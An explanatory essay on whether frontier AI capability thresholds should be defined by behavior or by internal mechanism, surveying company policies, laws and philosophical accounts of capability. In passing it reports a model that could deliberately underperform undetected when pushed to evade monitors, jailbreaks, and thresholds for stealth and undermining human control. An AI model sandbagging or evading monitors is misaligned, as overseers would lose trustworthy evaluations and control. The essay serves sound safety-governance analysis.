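# Should Dangerous Capability Thresholds Depend on Mechanism or Only on Behavior?

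## What is a capability threshold, and what would it mean for one to depend on mechanism?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an AI model must apply stronger safeguards or stop. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, set these thresholds for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

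Developers usually define a capability threshold by what a model can do, or can help a person do. This definition doesn't specify the model's mechanism, which is the internal process by which it produces its output. The model might work out an answer by a method that would also work on problems unlike any in its training data, or it might reproduce the answer to a similar problem in that data. Whether a threshold should take mechanism into account depends partly on what thresholds are for.

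### How a developer uses a threshold

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a simple one in which a language model gives would-be terrorists detailed guidance through biology protocols, supplying the expertise they lack. The developer then works out how capable a model would have to be for this to happen and sets that as the threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

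The next step is a capability evaluation, a test meant to show whether a model has reached the threshold. It might be a set of questions about failed experiments. Someone at the company weighs the results and decides whether the model has reached the threshold, which determines the safeguards it needs.

OpenAI went through most of this sequence in public in the summer of 2026. Under its policy, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and kept testing.

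Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company worried about contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led sessions, it also found working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

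OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. These included monitors that can stop unauthorized actions and a restriction that initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

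### Where capability thresholds came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in September 2023 that a developer should state what level of dangerous ability its current protections can handle, test for that level, and pause if the ability exceeds what those protections can handle. The first such policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), appeared the same month. It used the phrase "AI capability thresholds" and arranged the thresholds in ascending safety levels, loosely modeled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them. California law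 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers have also adopted the idea. At least one company has loosened what a threshold commits it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

Thresholds could instead be based on training compute. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, but it is two steps removed from harm. The Frontier Model Forum added that better algorithms can produce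 a dangerous model with less compute than people had thought necessary. A compute threshold would miss that model, and it would also make evaluators examine many large models that have only harmless abilities.

Other industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But aviation has long accident records and well-understood failure modes, while estimates of risk from AI are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, use risk thresholds to help set them, and keep compute as a first filter.

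This compromise moved attention from how much a developer had put into a model to what the model could do. Capability is still only a proxy for risk, though, and the cases for and against writing mechanism into a threshold both depend largely on whether doing so would give a better proxy.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a developer fears its next model could guide a person with basic training through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. It writes 100 troubleshooting questions, in which the model must explain why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it. (Similar tests already exist. The Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has 322 questions focused on troubleshooting experiments, and OpenAI uses a test in which models must find and fix real errors in expert-written protocols.) The developer decides in advance to treat at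 least 85 correct answers as a sign that a model has crossed the threshold. Two models each answer 90 questions correctly.

The first is the recall model. Its training data contained near-copies of the questions, and it answers by drawing on those memorized cases. The second is the general model, which had no such material in its training data and uses a method that carries over to new cases. This example is deliberately simplified, as real models may well do some of both.

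The 90 correct answers are behavioral evidence, meaning evidence from what a model outputs or does when given inputs. They look the same for both models. Mechanistic evidence is about the process behind the answers, and can come from a model's internals, its training data or its training history. If the developer searched the recall model's training data and found the near-copies, that would be mechanistic evidence.

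The two models might perform differently under distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases that arise in use. For example, a novice might need help with improvised equipment that no test question mentions. The general model will probably still give useful help, but the recall model may have memorized nothing that applies.

A score can also mislead because of how the testers got it. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. If the general model scores 70 when it answers unaided and 90 when it can search the scientific literature, the search tool is part of the elicitation. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if it could do the dangerous thing immediately, or after additional training and tooling that cost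 less than 1 percent of the model's original training cost. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got from a model and what someone else could get from it. If the company's testers reach 70 and an outsider later reaches 90 with the same model, the gap is 20 points.

Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability because it is being evaluated, is harder to catch. A sandbagging general model might give 50 correct answers in the test and 90 to a user the next day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. That test measured what Astra could do under pressure, and does not show that it sandbagged of its own accord.

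Even an accurate score of 90 measures the model's performance, not that of the person using it. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it, and measuring it takes a different kind of experiment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 40 percent succeed with it, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

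Developers increasingly gather such results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the general model, a developer might argue that the public can safely use it because its refusals and monitoring stop dangerous requests. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing. For example, someone might argue that the recall model can be released without extra safeguards because it would fail with any unfamiliar experiment.

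### Two questions and three positions

Whether the developer should treat the two models alike depends on two questions. The first is definitional and asks what property of a model the threshold is set on. The second is evidential and asks what shows that a model has crossed it. The two are easy to confuse because a test score seems to settle both.

Drink-driving law distinguishes between what a rule forbids and what can be used as evidence that someone broke it. A legislature can forbid driving while impaired by alcohol, which is a rule about behavior, or driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood, which is a rule about the driver's internal state. These are different offenses, but a court trying someone for impaired driving can still consider a blood test, because it helps show whether the driving was impaired.

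The Astra case has the same structure. The wording of the threshold was the same on September 1 as on August 7, but the evidence had changed. The worry about contamination was also about evidence. OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude memorized attacks, but if Astra had memorized the answers, its perfect score would be much weaker evidence of its capability.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that developers define their thresholds too loosely, so that reasonable observers could disagree over what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, for example. More tests will not resolve such disagreements if a developer cannot say which capability its threshold refers to.

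Three positions result.

On the behavior-only view, a threshold is defined by what a model does, and only behavioral evidence can show that a model has crossed it. Both models scored 90, so both have crossed it and need the same safeguards. A developer who holds this view can still test the models on 100 new questions. If the recall model then gets 40 right and the general model 88, the developer may treat them differently because they have now behaved differently. A difference in their training data alone would not justify different treatment.

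*Mechanism in the definition.* A model crosses this kind of threshold only if it does the task in a certain way. The threshold might be defined as "can solve unfamiliar laboratory problems by general reasoning". The general model has crossed it and the recall model has not, whatever their scores. Behavioral tests are still useful as indirect evidence of the mechanism. The recall model stays below the threshold even if its memorized cases include everything a novice would need for a real weapon, so a developer worried about that would have to write a separate threshold to cover it.

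*Behavior in the definition, mechanism as evidence.* On this view, the threshold is defined by what a model can do in the situations the threat model describes, and anything that helps predict this counts as evidence, including facts about internals and training. The general model's 90 is a fair guide to how it would perform in a real laboratory, so the developer should treat it as having crossed the threshold. The recall model's 90 is a poor guide because the near-copies may explain it, so the developer cannot yet say whether that model has crossed. The developer can test it again with new questions. In the meantime, it can apply safeguards, as OpenAI did while it was unsure about Astra. If the memorized cases turn out to cover what an attacker would need, the recall model has crossed the threshold even though it relies on memory.

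## How do current policies and laws define capability?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds without defining capability. The glossary in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, explains several kinds of capability level but has no entry for capability itself. Each company instead describes particular levels of ability, usually in a sentence or two, so readers can tell what a threshold covers only from its wording.

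That wording changes often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and revised its threshold for automated research twice in that time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing the framework, but OpenAI still used its existing Critical threshold when it classified Astra two weeks later.

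### What a model can do, or help someone do

OpenAI bases its thresholds on what an AI system could do, alone or by helping a person, that would make severe harm more likely. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

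A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices, defined as people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, make a known biological or chemical threat. It can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations. Neither definition mentions how the model arrives at its answers.

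The other two companies use similar terms. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and to the extra harm they could be expected to cause with a model's help.

These definitions compare people who have the model with people who don't, but the companies allow the second group different tools. OpenAI allows them unlimited use of any tool that existed in 2021. Google DeepMind allows them everything except generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons allows them the best AI models of 2023.

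OpenAI's baseline discounts help that was already available, whether the model recalled it or worked it out. The recall model got its 90 correct answers from memorized cases. If a novice could have found and used everything in those cases in 2021, the model gives no meaningful help and stays below OpenAI's threshold. But it may well reach the threshold if the cases include obscure laboratory know-how that a novice couldn't otherwise get.

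Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most openly functional. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs. The team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but with the model it could design and deploy a weapon without one, and the result could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. The model would meet the threshold whether it did this by storing an enormous number of past experiments or by understanding the biology.

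For AI research, the companies measure capability against human jobs. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind has a level for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. One of Anthropic's tests is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost.

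Including cost makes these thresholds partly economic. A model that could replace Anthropic's researchers at ten times their cost would not meet that test. If computing then became much cheaper, the same model would meet it without any change in its answers or internal workings.

### Thresholds that count outcomes

Some thresholds depend on what has happened in the world. OpenAI gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in self-improvement. The model can be a superhuman research agent, or it can bring about a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator.

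A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would also meet Anthropic's research threshold. The company must see or expect progress at double the baseline rate, which it defines as two years' progress in one, and it must be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means achieving 81-fold in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

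In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they greatly sped up research while something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it down by the same amount. Overall progress would then be steady, although it would be much slower without the tools. Anthropic reasoned that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may stay steady. It also acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to measure. Under this part of the definition, a model that stays below the threshold during a chip shortage could cross it in a year when chips are plentiful.

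Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 2.0 (February 2025) covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 (September 2025) covered only a model that "has been used" in this way, and dropped the figure. A model that could speed up AI development, but that nobody had yet used to do so, met the definition in version 2.0 but does not meet the one in version 3.0.

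An outcome threshold gives its warning late, but it has an advantage for the company that builds the model. With weapons, Google DeepMind has to worry that an outsider will put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers did. It doesn't expect anyone to work harder than it does at using AI for AI research, so it treats its own rate of progress as evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses this evidence and finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work.

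Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber thresholds have also moved toward outcomes, though expected rather than actual ones. Under the February 2025 version, a model reached one cyber level if it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper than they were with 2024 tools. Under the 2026 version, it must help with such attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Applying this requires estimating how many attackers there are and how well their targets can defend themselves, as well as what the model can do. The threshold is now close to the limits that aviation regulators place on risk itself.

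Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, depends partly on how the model is used. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic accurately labels the relevant column of its table "Capability or usage threshold". Two copies of one model could fall on opposite sides of this threshold if one helped train its successors and the other only answered customers' questions.

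### Known and novel threats

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is rated High if it can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, so the threat need not be new. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws, as Astra did, or by planning and carrying out new attack strategies from only a general instruction.

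Novelty looks at first like a requirement about mechanism. Training data can't contain the design of a weapon that nobody has designed, so the simplest form of recall can't produce one. The recall model might reach the lower tier, because it could have memorized published protocols for known agents, but it would struggle to reach the higher tier. The general model might reach both. The tiers could therefore separate the two models without anyone examining how either works.

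But both companies apply the word "novel" to the weapon or the attack, not to the thinking behind it. If a model found an unknown flaw in a browser by checking its code for a common programming mistake, the flaw would count toward OpenAI's threshold even though the method was routine. So would a new pathogen made by combining two published techniques.

OpenAI's reasons for the higher tier are also about defenders. OpenAI considers new cyber operations the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce, and it notes that society would have few safeguards against a new pathogen of the most dangerous class. These reasons apply however the model found the attack. They would justify a mechanism requirement only if some mechanisms were much more likely than others to produce such attacks, and even then the mechanism would only be evidence of the danger.

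Google DeepMind has no separate tier for novel weapons. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The tracked biological level differs from the higher one mainly in how much harm could result.

### DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Google DeepMind has come closest to naming a mental process in a threshold. In February 2025, it introduced two "Instrumental Reasoning" levels in version 2.0 of its framework. Instrumental reasoning is, roughly, working out what steps would serve a goal. Google DeepMind wrote the levels to address what it called deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems would purposefully undermine human control.

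Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model reached Level 1 if its instrumental reasoning gave it enough situational awareness and stealth that the company could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness meant the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment, and stealth meant the ability to get around basic oversight. For Level 1 models, the company proposed an automated monitor that would read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Level 2 began where such monitoring was no longer enough, and the company offered no measures for it beyond future research.

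The company was more tentative in Version 3.0, from September 2025. The new version kept both levels but labeled them illustrative and included no rules for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It also described monitoring as one possible mitigation at Level 1, whereas the February text had called it an effective mitigation.

Version 3.1 removed both levels in April 2026. Google DeepMind replaced the first with a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" tracked level and did not replace the second. Once a model reaches the new level, the company periodically assesses the risk from misalignment and adds safeguards if that risk is too high. The new name doesn't mention reasoning, but the definition still begins with "The instrumental reasoning abilities of the model" and is otherwise almost identical to the old Level 1.

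On a strict reading, that phrase makes the threshold depend on mechanism. A model might evade a monitor by copying the steps from a story in its training data about an AI that escapes its makers. It would have been stealthy, but arguably not through instrumental reasoning, so it might fall outside the definition.

Google DeepMind is unlikely to apply the definition this way. The company explains situational awareness and stealth as abilities to do things, and its glossary doesn't define instrumental reasoning or give a way to recognize it. The definition also ends with what the company "cannot rule out", and a model that had just evaded a monitor would be hard to rule out. The word "reasoning" probably describes how the company expects the danger to arise. It also fits the safeguard, since a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can catch a plan only if the model writes it down.

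The old Level 2 was unusual because it depended on the quality of the monitoring, so a better monitor could have brought a model back below it without any change to the model. Anyone applying it would have had to know how much of the model's thinking appeared in its written output. That is a question about mechanism, even though the level was about the failure of oversight.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, calls the surviving definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show whether a model meets it. Removing the reference to reasoning would not fix this, because whether a model has "enough" stealth to make human control doubtful is no easier to measure.

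### What a model tends to do

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. For example, a model may be able to lie convincingly but rarely do so. Propensities are patterns of behavior, but people usually discuss them because they want to know what underlies the behavior, such as the model's goals.

OpenAI describes two of its Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity". Research Categories are areas that OpenAI is studying but has not yet set High and Critical thresholds for. If a High or Critical model shows either the ability or the propensity to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are adequate despite this.

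Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly consider a model's propensities after it has crossed a capability threshold, to help decide how much protection is enough. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal", so a model can cross it without having any harmful goal. Evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive can then support the argument that it is safe. Google DeepMind similarly allows a model past the stealth level to go ahead if it is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

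For its research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers also make a strong argument that nobody has "deliberately or inadvertently trained" their models to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The first option is a requirement about inner process, because it concerns a model's goals and how it got them. But it applies to the safeguards for a model that has already crossed the threshold, and isn't used to decide whether a model has crossed it.

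### Laws and other developers

Lawmakers have largely borrowed from the companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws now influence the companies too. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the new document relies on the compute thresholds in those laws.

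SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers of these models must publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose the thresholds, but the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

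The Californian law also excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model. This exception would apply both to a recall model that only repeated published textbooks and to a general model that worked out the same facts for itself. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, it depends on what is available elsewhere, not on how the model produced the information.

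New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered harms on a similar scale: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. One way a model could cause such harm under the act was by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Those are states of mind, but the act applied them to a hypothetical human, so a court could classify the conduct without deciding whether the model intended anything. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

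The EU gives propensities a more formal place. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so its standard rises as they improve. Under the code of practice from July 2025, developers who sign must divide each serious risk into tiers defined by capabilities, and may add propensities, estimates of risk or other measures. They must also consider a model's affordances, which are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as the tools it can use and how closely people oversee it. Their elicitation must be strong enough to match what a malicious user could manage. The code's list of capabilities includes a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether it can tell that someone is testing it. Although this is a kind of reasoning, developers can test for it by observing the model's behavior.

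Meta's February 2025 framework started with catastrophic outcomes and identified the scenarios that could produce them. A model reached the highest level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of those scenarios. However capable the model was, it did not reach that level if existing tools would have been enough to carry out the scenario.

xAI's framework of August 2025 relied on test scores instead. One of its criteria for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. This sounds like a measurement of inner process. In practice, the testers find out what the model "believes" by asking it neutral questions, then compare those answers with what it says when it has a reason to lie. They are comparing two sets of outputs. The criterion also treated the score as the thing that mattered, whereas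 OpenAI treats scores as indications that a model may have crossed a threshold.

| Policy or law | What a model can do or help with | Outcomes and use | Propensity or inner process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nearly all thresholds | Faster AI progress, as one way to reach Critical | "Ability and propensity" in two Research Categories |
| Anthropic | Both weapons thresholds; replacing its research staff | Doubled AI progress; reliance and access in the sabotage threshold | Propensities and trained goals, when judging safeguards |
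| Google DeepMind | Automating research teams; stealth and situational awareness | Expected harm from weapons and cyberattacks; actual acceleration of AI research | "Instrumental reasoning" in the stealth level; propensities when judging safeguards |
| Meta (2025) | Enabling a catastrophic scenario | Catastrophic outcomes as the starting point | None |
| xAI (2025) | Scores on chosen tests | None in the criterion discussed here | Rate of dishonest answers |
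| EU code of practice | Required in every risk tier | Estimates of risk, optional | Propensities, optional |
| SB 53 | Expert-level weapons help, unsupervised crimes, escaping control | Minimum number of casualties or amount of damage | None in the definition of risk |
| RAISE Act (as passed) | Weapons; unsupervised crimes | Minimum number of casualties or amount of damage | Crimes that require a state of mind, judged as if a human had acted |

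### What developers accept as evidence

A functional definition doesn't require a developer to rely only on behavioral tests, and none of the three largest policies does. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score that indicates a model may have crossed the threshold. Its safety advisory group can then ask for further work, such as laboratory studies or sessions with outside experts. The final decision is based on "the totality of available evidence", including how sound the testing methods were. OpenAI also treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

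This allows wide use of facts about mechanism. For example, the advisory group would have reason to discount a biology test score if the test were contaminated.

Developers already use some facts about a model's history to help decide how much testing it gets. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below High, it ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a smaller or modified version unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Google DeepMind considers a model's origin, size and scores on general tests when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment.

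In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. It began instead to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. The safeguards for automated research in its 2026 policy include a plan to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, in assessing how Anthropic's models tend to behave. For the weapons thresholds, the policy neither requires nor excludes interpretability evidence.

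## What does it mean for a model to have a capability?

One model refuses to troubleshoot an experiment until someone finds the right prompt. Another can do it only with a search engine, and a third only after a week of extra training. All three can troubleshoot experiments in some sense, but the companies don't define capability, so it is unclear which sense counts toward their thresholds.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), base their definition on an old idea in philosophy, that a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. In this sense, a swimmer asleep on the sofa can swim. Likewise, a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

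### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers use a simpler definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. They object with the example of Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen them all before and memorized the labels. His perfect score shows that he can recognize these vases, but it isn't evidence that he can spot a forgery.

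The "trying" condition is meant to exclude cases like Kevin's. A model tries to do X, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. Their proposed behavioral test is whether the output changes when, and only when, the input changes in ways that matter for the task.

Suppose someone asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we replace the plus sign with "plus". Now suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The answer is still correct, but the model is following an instruction that happens to give the right number, so it will also answer 57 when the question is 24 + 34.

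The same test works on the recall model. One question might describe a DNA-copying reaction that failed because the temperature was too high. An evaluator can rewrite it so that the temperature is fine but the enzyme is years out of date. If the model still blames the temperature, it was matching the question to an old case. The general model should change its diagnosis.

Harding and Sharadin admit that this test has limits. It can't distinguish two processes that give the same outputs under all conditions, and it may be unclear how much a question must be reworded before a model can no longer answer it from memory. In such cases, they say, finding the best explanation may require looking inside the model. Their definition therefore isn't purely behavioral, although they apply it mostly by looking at behavior.

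### How reliable, and under what conditions?

A model that output random words regardless of its prompt would have a tiny chance of producing any given answer, including a correct proof or a working program, but nobody would say it could write proofs or programs. Harding and Sharadin therefore require success across a range of cases. They don't say how much success is enough, because that depends on the ability. They note that a single instance of hate speech, for example, might be worrying.

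The danger of a model that rarely succeeds depends largely on how easily the user can check its answers. If a model writes a working cyberattack in 2 percent of attempts, an attacker who can test each one automatically has about a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 200 tries. A novice in a laboratory can't test answers this quickly, since each wrong one could waste weeks of work and materials. So a 2 percent success rate might be high enough for a cybersecurity threshold but matter very little for a biological one.

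Harding and Sharadin define the model as its architecture and parameters, which together compute a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These stay fixed, and everything else is a background condition: the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing among the scored tokens, any tools, and any filters on the output. A model has an ability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. This standard is lenient, since one good way of prompting the model is enough. But a prompt that states the answer doesn't count, because the model is only repeating what the user wrote.

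They also allow for a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability. To assess it, the evaluator holds fixed whatever the developer controls and varies only what a user could change. Kevin could make a good living at an auction house that sold only vases he had seen. Similarly, a model that has memorized its answers has a deployment-specific ability in any setting where all the questions are familiar. The recall model may lack the general ability to troubleshoot experiments and still be able to troubleshoot every experiment that a particular attacker would run. A capability threshold built on a threat model mainly concerns this deployment-specific ability.

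### Refusals, tools and further training

A model that refuses is the easiest of the three opening cases. Developers often train models to refuse using human preferences between possible answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves what it can do intact. They note that this training changes the parameters relatively little, that further training easily undoes it, and that jailbreaks get around it. On this view, Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests reflects how often the model tries to do harmful things.

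An evaluator should therefore exclude refusals before calculating a score. If a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 36 of the other 40 right, it succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on such a figure when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions, and the 40 it attempted here might well be the easy ones.

A harder case is a model trained so well to refuse that no prompt could ever get it to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do something it could never be brought to attempt. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be "practically available" to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it. A perfect refuser would then lack the ability, though Astra is far from being one.

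A perfect content filter is different, because it sits outside the model. The model and filter together can't produce the harmful output, but the model alone still can, just as a vase in bubble wrap is still fragile. Thresholds need to be based on what the model can do without the filter. Otherwise, adding a filter could bring a model below a threshold, and the developer would no longer need the safeguards required above it and could remove the filter.

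The search tool that raised the general model's score from 70 to 90 is a background condition, so on the conditional analysis the model can perform at the higher level. Harding and Sharadin add that when the surrounding software becomes very complex, it makes more sense to treat the whole arrangement as a new model. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues similarly distinguish a trained system from an "embedded system" that can also use tools or human instructions, and they recommend saying which one a claim is about. A capability threshold should cover whatever system an attacker could realistically put together. If the tool is a database that already contains the answers, the model may be adding very little, and giving people the database without the model would show how much it adds.

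When a model is trained further, the conditional analysis draws a distinction that a threshold may not need. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a different model, so its success doesn't strictly belong to the original. But if the retraining took very little computing power, they treat that success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. Anthropic's first policy drew the line at 1 percent of the original training cost, which is $2 million for a model that cost $200 million to train. The philosophical question of whether such training uncovers an ability or creates one matters less to a developer worried about theft, because either way the thief ends up with a model that can do the dangerous thing.

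### Why failure and success can both mislead

The conditional analysis rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s between competence, which is what a system knows or has the underlying capacity to do, and performance, which is what it does on some occasion. Firestone explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) why psychologists find this distinction useful. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare for longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them puppet shows in which objects float in mid-air. Babies seem to know about gravity but lack motor control.

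Sometimes a failure does reflect a lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more plausible that he lacked the capacity for language.

Firestone applied the same reasoning to image-recognition networks. One network made an apparent mistake when it confidently labeled a pattern of meaningless bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Under a similar restriction in a study by Firestone and a colleague, people's choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict. Firestone could not attribute other failures to an unfair test. For example, nine networks did little or no better than chance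 at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

Similar reversals have happened with language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people did better than models at handling deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers are quick to say that a good score may hide a lack of competence, but slow to say that a bad score may hide competence. For someone applying a capability threshold, overlooking hidden competence is the more dangerous mistake.

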